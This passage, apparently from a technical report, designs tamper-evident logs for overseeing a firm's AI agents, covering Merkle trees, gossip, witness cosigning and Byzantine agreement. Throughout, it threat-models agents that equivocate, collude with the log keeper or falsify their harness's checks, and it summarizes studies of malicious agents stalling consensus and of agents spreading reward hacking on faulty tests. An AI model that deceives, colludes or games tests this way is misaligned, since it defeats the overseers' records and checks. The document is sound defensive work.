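If A and C compare their heads, they will find the same size but different roots. A log of seven entries has exactly one root, so at least one head must be false. Anyone with the keeper's public key can check the two signatures and reach the same conclusion, without seeing any entries or trusting A or C. In *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015) accept only conflicting signed heads as perfect evidence against a log. They also count it as a conflict when a later head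 has a smaller size, because the log is only supposed to grow.

Such a pair proves that someone used the keeper's key to sign conflicting histories, but not why. A thief with the key could have signed them, or an honest keeper could have restored its log from a backup that ended at entry 6 and then put a different entry at position 7.

A careful keeper would avoid signing two heads of the same size. It could add another entry to C's tree before signing, so that C's head covers eight entries and A's covers seven. If A or C then asks for a consistency proof between the two heads, the keeper can't produce a valid one, but it can ignore the request. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) points out that outsiders may be unable to tell a refusal from a network error. An invalid proof doesn't help either, because the keeper doesn't sign its proofs and A could have made up a bad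 one. A and C have good reason to distrust the keeper, but no evidence that would convince a third party.

C can prove this suspicion if it has kept the hashes of its eight entries. Anyone can use them to compute the root for all eight, which matches the head C holds, and the root for the first seven, which differs from the head A holds. The keeper signed both heads, so it can no longer blame the network. The hashes of 10,000 agent actions take up only 320 kilobytes, whereas a browser can hardly keep a copy of a log that covers the whole web.

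The keeper can also deceive C without creating a conflict, by continuing to show it the six-entry tree. That tree is genuine and A's tree extends it, so a consistency proof between them succeeds. C will find out only if it learns of a larger head or requires a recent one.

### When an agent equivocates

Suppose instead that the keeper is honest, and B tells A that the firm owes €4,200 but tells C that it owes €3,100. The harness logs both messages, and every reader sees the same log with both entries. The readers' heads would therefore match, and a reader could find the conflict only by comparing the messages themselves.

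Different messages from B are also weaker evidence than different heads from the keeper. Two different roots for the same log size prove that the keeper signed conflicting heads, but B may have corrected its sum between the two messages. B's harness could rule this out by signing each statement with a label such as "invoice total, version 1". Two different amounts under the same label would then prove that the harness signed conflicting statements.

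If B and the keeper collude, the keeper can put the first message in A's tree and the second in C's. No reader then sees both messages, so the agents must again compare their tree heads. Readers should therefore check that they have the same log before they look for contradictions in it.

### Passing heads between readers

Gossip is a way to bring conflicting heads together. Chuat and colleagues designed theirs for the web, where a certificate vouches for a site's identity and a dishonest log could show a false certificate only to its victim. Browsers don't normally talk to each other, so web servers carry the heads between them. In outline, Chuat and colleagues' simpler protocol works like this:

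1. A browser gets a signed head from the log and stores it.
2. When it visits a website, it sends the head along with its ordinary encrypted request.
3. The web server replies with the largest head it has received so far.
4. Both sides check the signatures. If the sizes are equal, the roots must match. If not, each side asks the log for a consistency proof.
5. If the proof is valid, both sides keep the larger head and discard the smaller one.
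6. The server passes the larger head on to its next visitor.

Discarding the smaller head does not weaken detection. The larger head provably extends it, so any history that conflicts with the smaller head also conflicts with the larger one.

When a browser or server notices that two signed heads conflict, it sends both to everyone it contacts, and the recipients can distrust the log at once. If a proof is missing or invalid, it sends a warning instead. Recipients must query the log themselves before passing the warning on, since a liar could otherwise discredit an honest log.

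In a second version, each message contains two heads and the consistency proof between them, so the recipient seldom needs to request one from the log. Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with one user in a thousand gossiping. Those users made about seven million encrypted connections every two hours. Over the same interval, the simpler protocol added about 602,000 queries to the log, and the second added about 408. Fewer queries also make it harder for an attacker watching the log's traffic to pick out victims who don't gossip.

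About 70 per cent of gossiping browsers in the second version had a head less than a day old. Without gossip, the figure was below 22 per cent for browsers that contacted the log only about certificates they hadn't seen before. When browsers gossiped through google.com alone, the figure was 64 per cent. A busy hub can evidently spread heads almost as well as the 287 servers in the main simulation, but an attacker would then need to corrupt only that hub. No log in this simulation showed different readers different histories, so the figures measure how fast heads spread among honest participants, not how often gossip detects a dishonest log.

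*Gossiping in CT*, a draft internet specification, adds auditors who collect heads from web servers. It also covers logs that accept an entry but never add it to any tree. Certificate logs sign a promise to add each certificate within a set time. In the draft, browsers return these promises to the websites concerned, which pass them to auditors. In the supplier example, A should likewise keep the keeper's signed acknowledgement of A's withdrawal, in case the keeper never adds the withdrawal to a tree.

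An attacker may flood a server with data to make it delete an incriminating head. Nordberg and colleagues propose that servers keep every head for 14 days. They accept at most one head an hour from each log, which comes to at most 336 heads per log, or less than seven megabytes for 20 logs. A dishonest keeper can't easily fill that space with extra heads, because those heads would be evidence against it.

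### The chance of missing a conflict

Suppose the firm now has ten agents and the keeper wants to deceive C. Of C's nine peers, three are honest and hold a head from the other history. The other six collude with the keeper and repeat C's own head back to it. If C asks three peers at random, it misses the conflict only when all three are colluders:

$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{\binom{9}{3}} = \frac{20}{84} \approx 24\%.$$

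If C independently draws three of the nine peers in each round, the chance of missing the conflict in all three rounds is $(20/84)^3$, or about 1.3 per cent. Random sampling is a poor choice in such a small group. Any seven of the nine peers must include an honest one, so asking all nine would certainly find the conflict.

This calculation assumes that C's questions reach the peers it picked and that C receives their answers. If the keeper controls the network, it can block every honest answer, and C will miss the conflict however many rounds it tries. If the peers' connections aren't authenticated, the keeper can also replace an honest peer's head with the one it signed for C. Authenticating and encrypting the connections prevents this replacement, but the keeper can still block answers.

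Nordberg and colleagues recommend sending gossip over connections that already carry ordinary traffic, so that an attacker can't easily block the gossip without blocking the traffic too. Agents can do this by attaching their latest head to every message about their work. To keep A and C from comparing heads, the keeper would then have to cut off all contact between them, and C would at least notice that A had stopped answering.

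### What readers can rely on without outside contact

Readers who can't compare heads still have some protection if every participant signs the history it has seen. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a file system for a storage server that nobody trusts. In the simplest version, the server keeps an ordered list of every read and write. Before each operation, a user downloads the list, checks that it contains their own last operation, adds the new one, and signs the whole list.

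If the server hides A's latest write from B, B signs a list without it. Each user's list then lacks an operation that the other has signed for, so neither user will accept the other's list. The server must permanently hide each user's later operations from the other, because either user will detect the attack on seeing one. This guarantee is called fork consistency. Li and colleagues proved that their protocol provides it if the signatures and hashes are secure.

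They also explain why readers can't have a stronger guarantee without a trusted party online. Suppose A changes a file and goes offline, and B then reads the old version. B can't know whether the server dropped A's change or A never made one.

A plain Merkle log doesn't provide fork consistency because an agent signs only its own entry, not the history before it. After C has paid, the keeper could copy A's withdrawal into C's tree as entry 9, and C would think A had withdrawn too late. To prevent this, every harness should add the latest signed head it has checked to each new entry. A's next entry would then contain the head of A's seven-entry tree, and the keeper couldn't show that entry to C without giving C two conflicting heads. To hide the withdrawal from C, the keeper would have to hide all of A's later entries too.

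Li and colleagues suggest a small trusted machine that updates a single file through the server every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that the server could have started showing them different histories only within the last five seconds. In the supplier example, the outside auditor could run this machine, and C could refuse to pay whenever the latest update was missing. This would also stop payments during an ordinary network failure, which seems acceptable for large payments but not for every tool call.

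### Countersignatures from witnesses

Gossip may reveal a conflict only after C has paid. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) moves the check to before a reader accepts a log head. The log keeper sends each new head to a group of independent witnesses. In the logs that now use this method, each witness asks for a consistency proof from the last head it signed for that log and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The keeper attaches the countersignatures to the head, and readers reject any head with too few.

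Suppose C's tree reaches the witnesses first. Honest witnesses will then refuse to sign A's tree, because it doesn't extend the one they signed. A can't get a countersigned proof that its withdrawal is in the log, so it knows it must stop the payment some other way. If A's tree arrives first, C gets no acceptable head for the other history and doesn't pay. This works only if A waits for the countersignatures before treating its withdrawal as effective.

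The main advantage over gossip is that C can check the countersignatures with public keys it already has, without contacting anyone. An attacker who controls C's network connection and the log's signing key must still either obtain enough witnesses' keys or submit the false head to an honest witness and risk exposure.

Syta and colleagues' program, CoSi, combines the countersignatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In tests with simulated network delays, it collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. Adding it to a Certificate Transparency log took 315 lines of code. Collecting each signature separately became prohibitively slow beyond about 256 witnesses, but that limit doesn't matter for a firm with five or ten.

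A countersignature does not show that a log's entries are true or complete. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses do not check a log's contents. They would countersign a log with an invented approval as readily as an honest one, and they cannot detect that C's €900 payment is missing.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* shows that a witness now needs to store only one head for each log. The keeper supplies the consistency proof, so an organisation can afford to run a witness without charging for it. The example service looks up people's encryption keys by email address. A false key would let an attacker read someone's messages, so the service publishes its answers in a log. Its software accepts a head only if at least two of three witnesses have countersigned it. A Google team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own company, Geomys, run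 the witnesses. Collecting the countersignatures adds less than a second.

This choice of witnesses doesn't protect users from Geomys, which also runs the service. Geomys's witness could sign two conflicting histories while Google's honestly signed one and Mullvad's the other, giving each history the two signatures it needs. That hardly matters in a demonstration, but a firm that keeps its own log shouldn't count its own witness's signature toward the number required.

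Valsorda's first version also let the service show an old head to people checking for false keys, the same trick as showing C the tree of six entries. About 15 lines of code fixed this by checking the time on the countersignatures. An honest witness that has signed a head for seven entries won't put a new date on a head for six.

### What happened in Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency began as a response to targeted attacks. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that in August 2011 someone used a false certificate from the Dutch company DigiNotar to intercept the connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar already knew of a breach in its systems. A public log lets the site's owner see such a certificate, unless the log shows it only to the victims, which gossip was supposed to prevent.

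None of the gossip designs described here became part of ordinary browsing. In *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues judged the few existing protocols unsuitable for near-term use and objected that the protocols required blind trust in a global set of auditors. Nordberg and colleagues' draft has since expired.

The draft would have required website owners to install new software mainly for other people's benefit. It also had to protect users' privacy, because asking a log for an inclusion proof reveals which site a user has visited, and a log could track a user by giving them a head that nobody else has. Much of the draft therefore limits who may send which data to whom, and these rules made gossip more complicated.

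Browsers rely on several logs instead. Chrome and Safari require signed promises from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. Firefox began requiring two in 2025. Browsers accept these promises without first checking that the certificate is in the tree. An attacker must therefore corrupt several logs as well as a certificate issuer, but doesn't need to fool any witnesses. Syta and colleagues put the minimum at one issuer and two logs.

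Many of the known successes concern certificate issuers rather than logs. For example, Chrome began requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates in 2016, after Symantec had issued 187 without the site owners' knowledge. The faults found in logs have been fairly mundane. Some logs published inconsistent lists of the issuers they accept, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that the company retired one of its logs because of a software bug. Neither case was a split view, so they don't show how well the system would detect one. A successful split view might never be discovered, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

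Newer logs have stronger checks. Google's log for the Go programming language records a hash for every version of every code package that its download service has handled, and the Go software verifies an inclusion proof before accepting a download. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) adds that independent parties continuously check the log, so an attacker can't change an old entry unnoticed or hide a new one.

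### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Witnesses have progressed further than browser gossip. In the design of Sigsum, an open log system, countersigning by witnesses is a gossip protocol built directly into the log. Sigsum's threat model is an attacker who controls the signer's key, the log and its key, and a few of the witnesses, which is close to the case of an agent colluding with a log keeper. OmniWitness, a shared witness program, has covered several public logs, including Sigsum's, the Go log and one for Android software.

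Log keepers can now apply to the Witness Network, a public register from which witnesses automatically load the logs they should check. Many of the available witnesses are still for testing. According to a Transparency.dev page from April 2026 or earlier, Google's team had development and staging witnesses but was still preparing one for production. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that bugs are likely and that failures won't page anyone. IPng Networks promises to support its testing witness until December 2029.

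Many witnesses may also amount to only one independent party. Google's team gave 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, to trusted people around the world. An attacker would have to compromise many of them, but Transparency.dev acknowledges that a single team is responsible for the whole network. For a reader worried about that team, the 15 devices count as one witness.

Software can contain the same counting mistake. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signed software. Users could require confirmation from several logs, but the library didn't check that the confirmations came from different authorities, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed this. Anyone who builds a witness check for agents should test that it counts two signatures from one organisation only once.

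The recent warning about elliptic curves also affects witnesses. An early description of Sigsum allowed only Ed25519 signatures, to keep the software simple. IPng Networks already publishes a post-quantum ML-DSA key alongside the Ed25519 key for its testing witness. A firm choosing witnesses now should ask for ML-DSA, because anyone who could forge Ed25519 countersignatures could attach a full set of them to each of two different histories.

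### Agents on one operator's network

Gossip is much easier for a firm's agents than for browsers, because the agents have no browsing history to protect, the firm knows all the members of the group, and no outside website has to install anything. Each harness can attach its latest head to every message. The gateway can also collect the heads, since all the agents send it their tool calls.

However, the firm runs the network, the harnesses and often the log too, so it can make all ten agents agree on one history and show its auditor another. Gossip among the agents won't reveal this. Agents on one network can therefore protect each other against a dishonest outside keeper or an intruder in the log server, but they can't serve as independent witnesses against their own operator.

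The same limit applies to witnesses that the firm runs itself. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* describes how a single operator can spread witnesses over several regions, cloud providers and keys. This prevents an intruder who takes over one witness from rolling back the log, but the operator still can because it controls them all. For the auditor to rely on the log, at least some of the required witnesses must belong to organisations the firm can't direct. These witnesses receive only the log's size and root, so the entries can stay private.

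Countersignatures are especially well suited to agents with restricted network access. Many firms don't let agents connect freely to the internet, so those agents can't look for honest peers outside. The log keeper contacts the outside witnesses instead, and the harness needs only the witnesses' public keys. Those keys must come from a source that neither the keeper nor the agent can change, because otherwise an attacker could install its own witnesses.

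Chuat and colleagues assume that participants don't tamper with the gossip software or its data, but a dishonest agent that controls its harness can discard a conflicting head or falsely report that everything matches. The gateway should therefore compare heads itself and refuse a payment unless the request comes with a recent, countersigned head. A delay of less than a second matters little before a bank transfer, but a witness outage is more serious, so the firm must decide in advance which actions may continue without countersignatures.

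A user in Li and colleagues' file system always remembers their last operation, but a harness restarted from an old snapshot may have lost the latest head. A new agent has no earlier head at all, so the keeper can show it any history. The gateway can prevent both problems by storing the latest head for the whole group and giving it to each harness at startup.

Few systems for recording agent actions use outside witnesses yet. Figuera compared Sello, the protocol in which services sign receipts for agents' calls, with seven similar schemes and judged that only one fully met the requirement for a public log. Sello requires a log with witnesses, but Figuera timed it using a simulated log on the same computer. No one has measured how much delay the existing witnesses would add for a busy group of agents.

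## Deciding how many honest participants the log needs

A reader who accepts only countersigned log heads has to decide how many signatures to require. Requiring too few lets a few dishonest witnesses help the log keeper get two conflicting histories accepted, while requiring too many lets a few witnesses halt the log by refusing to sign. The right number depends on how many participants may be Byzantine, meaning they may do anything, including lie, collude or stay silent. Let $n$ be the number of participants and $f$ the largest number that may be Byzantine.

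### Three generals and one traitor

The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor and their messages are unsigned. Suppose B is the commander and tells A and C how much the firm owes. A hears "€4,200" from B, but C reports that B said "€3,100". Either B told them different amounts or C is lying, and A can't tell which. If C is lying, then B is honest and A must use B's figure of €4,200. Since A can't tell the two cases apart, it must also use €4,200 when B is the liar. In that case C must use €3,100 by the same argument, so the two honest agents act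 on different amounts.

Larger groups have a similar limit. Suppose nine generals had a method that worked despite three traitors. Three generals could use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. A single traitor would control only three parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. The same argument works for any number of traitors $f$, so a group needs at least $3f+1$ members to tolerate $f$ traitors. Lamport and colleagues also prove that requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower this number.

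A solution exists with $3f+1$ generals, where $f$ is the maximum number of traitors. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander said, then takes the majority of what it has heard. If there may be more than one traitor, the generals must also pass on the reports they receive from each other, and the number of messages grows quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, one order takes 3,609 messages.

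### What signatures and time limits change

The argument about A and C works only if C can misquote B, which B's signature would prevent. If B signs two different amounts, A and C can compare them and both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as paying nothing. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures let the loyal generals agree no matter how many traitors there are.

However, the generals must also be able to detect a missing message, so they need to know how long a message can take to arrive. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) analyzes what happens when they don't know this limit.

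| Limits on message delay and processing speed | Participants needed without signatures | Participants needed with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | $3f+1$ | Any number of liars is tolerable |
| Unknown, or valid only from some unknown moment on | $3f+1$ | $3f+1$ |
| None | No deterministic protocol works, even if one participant merely crashes | The same |

The middle row is realistic for most networks, which usually deliver messages promptly but sometimes don't. Signatures don't help there, because they prove what a participant said to one recipient but not that it told the others the same thing. A participant also can't distinguish a liar that stays silent from an honest participant with a slow connection, so it must be ready to act after hearing from only $n-f$ participants, some of which may be liars.

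Protocols for such networks can still guarantee that honest participants never disagree, however late messages arrive. But they cannot guarantee a decision until messages start arriving within a predictable time. This tradeoff suits a payment log, because a late payment does less harm than two conflicting histories.

### How many witnesses must sign

The number of countersignatures follows from the same reasoning. Suppose two conflicting heads each collect $t$ signatures from the same $n$ witnesses. At least $2t-n$ witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so all of those witnesses are dishonest. A fork is therefore impossible if the overlap has to be larger than $f$:

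$$2t-n>f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t>\frac{n+f}{2}.$$

Dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign anything. If the log is to keep going without them, the honest ones must be enough:

$$t\le n-f.$$

Both conditions can hold only if $(n+f)/2<n-f$, which means $n>3f$. The smallest such group has $3f+1$ witnesses.

With ten witnesses, of whom three may be dishonest, $t$ must be more than 6.5 and at most 7.

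| Signatures required | Can two conflicting heads both qualify? | Can three witnesses halt the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes, with three liars and three honest witnesses behind each | No |
| 7 | No, because each would need four of the seven honest witnesses | No |
| 8 | No | Yes |

By this rule, the key lookup service that Geomys runs would need a fourth witness and a third signature to withstand one dishonest witness.

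A firm can also count lying witnesses and offline witnesses separately. For large payments, it might require signatures from nine of ten witnesses. At least eight witnesses would then have to sign both of two conflicting heads, so even seven liars couldn't produce a fork, but two offline witnesses could stop all large payments.

Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, derive the same limit of $n>3f$ for servers that store signed data. Unsigned data requires more than $4f$ servers, because the honest servers must then outvote values the liars invent. The lower requirement for signed data is another reason to sign log heads.

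The calculation counts a witness as honest only if it remembers what it signed, so one restored from an old backup counts towards $f$.

### Blocking a fork or finding it afterwards

Detecting a fork takes fewer witnesses than preventing one. If readers require only $f+1$ signatures, which is four when $f=3$, at least one honest witness has signed every head they accept. The keeper can still get two conflicting heads accepted by sending them to different honest witnesses, but the honest witnesses will find the conflict if they share every head they sign with each other. The log can keep running as long as $f+1\le n-f$, so $2f+1$ witnesses are enough. With $f=3$, that is seven witnesses instead of the ten needed to prevent a fork.

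PeerReview, which exposes faulty participants from their signed hashes, needs even less, only one honest checker for each participant. But neither method helps C if it has already paid. A firm could reasonably require seven of ten signatures before a bank transfer and only four before a file is read, since it can investigate an improper file read later but may never recover the money.

### Letting several machines keep the log

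A witness threshold prevents forks, but it guarantees progress only if the log keeper is honest. Suppose the keeper sends one head to four honest witnesses and a conflicting head to the other three honest witnesses, while the three liars stay silent. The first head gets four signatures and the second gets three. Neither can reach seven, because honest witnesses won't sign a head that conflicts with the last one they signed. The keeper can also leave A's withdrawal of its approval out of the log, and the witnesses won't know that A submitted it.

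Byzantine agreement solves both problems by replacing the single keeper with several machines, or replicas, that each store the whole log. The best-known protocol is Castro and Liskov's Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) describe in *Attested Append-Only Memory*. With ten replicas and $f=3$, it works like this:

1. A's harness sends its withdrawal to all ten replicas.
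2. One replica, the primary, proposes a position for it, say entry 7.
3. Each of the others tells all the replicas that it has received this proposal. A replica continues once seven of them, counting the primary, support the same proposal.
4. Each replica that has got this far announces it to the others and again waits for seven matching messages.
5. The replicas add the entry and reply to A, which accepts the result after four identical replies, since at least one must be honest.

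If the primary ignores the withdrawal, the other replicas time out and replace the primary with another replica. A single machine can therefore no longer suppress an entry, though the primary can still influence the order of concurrent entries, as a single log keeper can.

These five steps take about 200 messages for one entry, compared with about 20 to request and return ten countersignatures. Replicas can send fewer messages per entry by agreeing on a batch of entries at once.

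If there are more dishonest replicas than the protocol allows, the honest ones get no warning. Chun and colleagues give an example with four replicas, two of them dishonest, in which the two honest ones briefly cannot reach each other. The protocol requires three matching messages. The dishonest replicas work with one honest replica to record A's withdrawal as entry 7, then with the other to record B's test run as entry 7. Each honest replica has the three matching messages it needs and no sign that the other has a different entry 7.

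Over a long enough period, the number of faulty replicas is likely to exceed what the log can tolerate. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2009), in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity*, write that long-running services inevitably exceed their fault limits. An operator that must keep a log for years should therefore deposit its old heads with outsiders, even if the replicas are sound today.

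Agreement also doesn't show that an entry is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device can supply a meaningless value, and that their solution can at most make every processor use the same value. If B submitted a false invoice total, ten replicas would all agree on that false total.

### A small memory that cannot contradict itself

The $3f+1$ requirement exists because liars can tell different participants different things. Chun and colleagues prevent this by giving each replica a small trusted component, attested append-only memory, which works even if the rest of the replica lies.

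The component keeps a numbered log. Software can add a value at the next number but has no command to replace an earlier one. The component signs a statement of which value is at which number, and other replicas accept a message only if it includes such a statement. A dishonest replica that has put A's withdrawal at number 7 can't get a signature for B's test run at the same number.

This changes the calculation. Two groups of $t$ replicas no longer need an honest replica in common, because even a dishonest one can support only one of two conflicting entries. They need just one replica of any kind in common:

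$$2t-n\ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad t\le n-f,$$

which together require $n\ge 2f+1$. Seven replicas can therefore tolerate three liars, where PBFT needs ten. A group of ten could tolerate four.

The researchers also built a more cautious version that uses the memory only to protect the log's users. With ten replicas, it keeps running despite three faulty ones, as PBFT does. If four to six are faulty, it may stop, but it never gives users conflicting histories. They suggest it for applications such as high-volume banking, and it would suit C's payments too.

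A trusted component can also help when there is only one log keeper. A reader sends a fresh random number and asks for the last entry, and the component signs its answer together with that number. The keeper then can't replay an old answer, so C would learn about A's withdrawal if it was in the log.

In a test with a network file system, the version that needs only $2f+1$ replicas was about 4 per cent slower than PBFT and about 24 per cent slower than a single unprotected server. The component in this test was ordinary software, so the figures don't show how fast a hardware version would be. The speed of a hardware version matters because most ways of building the component are secure only if the operator is honest. A library or virtual machine can protect the component from an intruder in the main program, but not from the operator, who controls the whole computer. Only dedicated hardware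 or a service run by someone else protects against a dishonest operator, and the auditor then has to trust the hardware's maker or the service's provider.

### Asking language models to agree

All of these results assume that an honest participant follows the protocol exactly. Whether the agents themselves should vote on what belongs in the log therefore depends partly on how well language models carry out such a vote.

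In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a very simple task. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent a proposal and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

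Even with no liars, only 41.6 per cent of 600 games ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. A short program would have reached valid agreement in every game in a single round by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

When the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, the larger model's success rate was 59.1 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent without the warning. None of the agents in these games were malicious, so the warning alone made agreement harder.

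The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest copies of the larger model. Even one malicious agent made successful agreement collapse. The honest agents mostly ran out of time before settling on any number, and they seldom settled on a bad one. One misaligned agent could therefore stop a log that depended on such votes.

These malicious agents were weaker than real Byzantine participants, because the simulator made them send the same message to everyone. But both models are small by current standards, and each setting had only 25 games. Better models would probably agree more often, but a firm seems to have little reason to test that on its payment log.

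### Six malicious agents in seven

A different experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language-model agents could tolerate six malicious members, far beyond the classical limit of two. In their best setting, the group gave the right answer every time.

The agents answered mathematics questions and questions that test a model's judgement about safety. Each answer came with a confidence score. Agents adopted a neighbour's answer if it had a higher score than their own, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average score. One confident agent with the right answer could therefore outweigh six others.

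The "malicious" agents were just a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in a group with GPT-4o mini, and were not trying to deceive anyone. The researchers used only ten questions for each task, chosen so that the stronger model usually succeeded and the weaker one often failed. The perfect score came from a method that reads confidence from a model's internal activity. When the agents stated their own confidence, a fully connected group was right on 90 per cent of the mathematics questions but only 30 per cent of the safety questions.

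*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with an agent that lied. Each group had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 common-sense questions in a fully connected group, average accuracy fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent. The strong agents were right 85 per cent of the time before they heard from the others and 17 per cent afterwards.

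Lee and colleagues did better by having each agent score the answers it received, instead of trusting the sender's score, and discard some of the worst. Average accuracy then stayed at 69.5 per cent. This defence is sensible for questions that an agent can check for itself.

The result from Zheng and colleagues doesn't help with a log, because they measured whether a right answer survives among wrong ones. A log needs honest agents to end up with the same value, which is what Berdoz and colleagues measured. In the forked log, A's withdrawal and B's test run are both genuine entries, so an agent can't work out which one is entry 7 by being sceptical or good at mathematics. And if six of seven agents are dishonest, only one honest agent is left, so agreement among honest agents is guaranteed. The study by Zheng and colleagues therefore doesn't refute the classical limit.

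### Why the votes belong in ordinary code

Agreeing on a log means comparing hashes, checking signatures and counting to seven. None of this calls for judgement, and an ordinary program does it the same way every time. A language model may lose count or vote to continue for no good reason, and each such mistake reduces the number of liars the log can tolerate. A model that reads the entries can also be swayed by a persuasive message in one of them, which can't happen to a program that only hashes them. Using models to vote is also slower, because each vote takes another model call.

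*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which language models write answers and score each other's work. Ordinary code signs the messages, makes sure that all the scoring agents receive the same ones, and combines the scores so that a dishonest minority has limited influence. The system assumes that most writers and most scorers are honest, and that message delays have known limits. A shared action log is simpler because agents don't have to score anything.

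The voting programs, like the log's signing key, belong on machines that no agent can reach, because if C can change the program that votes on its behalf, C in effect casts that vote itself.

### Ten copies of one model

The threshold of seven in ten is only as good as the assumption that at most three participants are faulty at the same time. Suppose ten agents do control their own votes and each has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that more than three are faulty is

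$$\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{10-k}\approx 0.1\%.$$

If all ten agents are copies of one model, and the same trigger makes all of them faulty 5 per cent of the time, the chance of more than three faults is 5 per cent. That is about fifty times the chance if they failed independently. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each agent fails at the same rate in both cases.

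Even a small risk of shared failure outweighs the risk from independent failures. If a common trigger occurs 1 per cent of the time and each agent otherwise has a 4 per cent chance of failing independently, the chance of more than three faults is about 1 per cent, ten times the independent figure. Adding agents doesn't reduce the shared risk. With 31 agents and a limit of ten liars, independent faults would exceed the limit less than once in a million cases, but a common trigger that occurs 5 per cent of the time would still cause more than ten faults 5 per cent of the time.

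A single sentence in the instructions could be a trigger of this kind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. Seven per cent of agents working alone broke this rule, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any of each other's work.

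The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Even if each of ten agents decided independently whether to cheat, the chance that more than three would do so is about 42 per cent at the team rate. At the rate for agents working alone without that sentence, the chance is under half a per cent.

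Cheating also spread between agents. Among those that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. In the team experiments, a shared file showed agents what each teammate had submitted and whether it passed. An action log that agents can read is much like this file, so it could also spread cheating.

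The study is good evidence against treating agents' faults as independent, though it doesn't show that agents would sign two histories, which is different from passing a faulty test. Faults were also shared in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, where the liar misled the strong agents along with the weak ones.

Malkhi and Reiter raised this problem for ordinary servers. An attacker may be able to break into several servers together if they have identical hardware and software. Malkhi and Reiter propose listing the groups that might fail together and treating each group as one participant. For signed data, the log is safe only if no three of these groups together include every participant.

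Suppose the ten agents use three different models, and any one model might have a fault that affects all its copies. The three groups together include every agent, so no threshold can both prevent forks and keep the log running. With four models, the firm could require approval from three of them, provided that only one model is faulty at a time. This assumes that the same trigger doesn't cause faults in more than one model, but a badly worded instruction sent to all ten agents may affect every model.

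Witnesses that run ordinary code avoid the faults of language models, but ten copies of one witness program have the same bugs. A firm should therefore count independent programs as well as independent organisations before choosing $f$.

### The three tools compared

Most firms will want a Merkle-tree log because the other tools rely on its signed heads. Gossip adds little overhead for agents that already exchange messages. Full agreement among replicas is worth the overhead mainly when a single log keeper might withhold entries and nobody can wait to find out whether it has. For the supplier's bill, a Merkle log with signatures from seven of ten independent witnesses would be enough.

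| | Merkle-tree log | Gossip | Byzantine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects or prevents | Detects edits, deletions, truncation and reordering of committed entries | Detects different histories once two readers compare heads | Prevents different histories, and prevents one machine from suppressing a submitted entry |
| Misses | Different histories for different readers; actions never submitted; false entries | Conflicts that honest readers never get to compare; actions never submitted; false entries | Actions never submitted; false entries; forks if too many replicas lie |
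| Assumes | A secure hash function, and a reader who kept an earlier head | Honest readers on both histories, with a connection that the keeper can't block | At most $f$ liars among $3f+1$ replicas, or among $2f+1$ with attested memory, and a network that eventually settles down |
| Costs | About a millisecond per action and 448 bytes per proof at 10,000 entries in the program by Zhang | A signed head with each message, storage for old heads, and a delay before anyone notices | About 200 messages per entry or batch for ten replicas, and a halt if too many stop answering |

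## Reconstructing an incident from records the agents may have falsified

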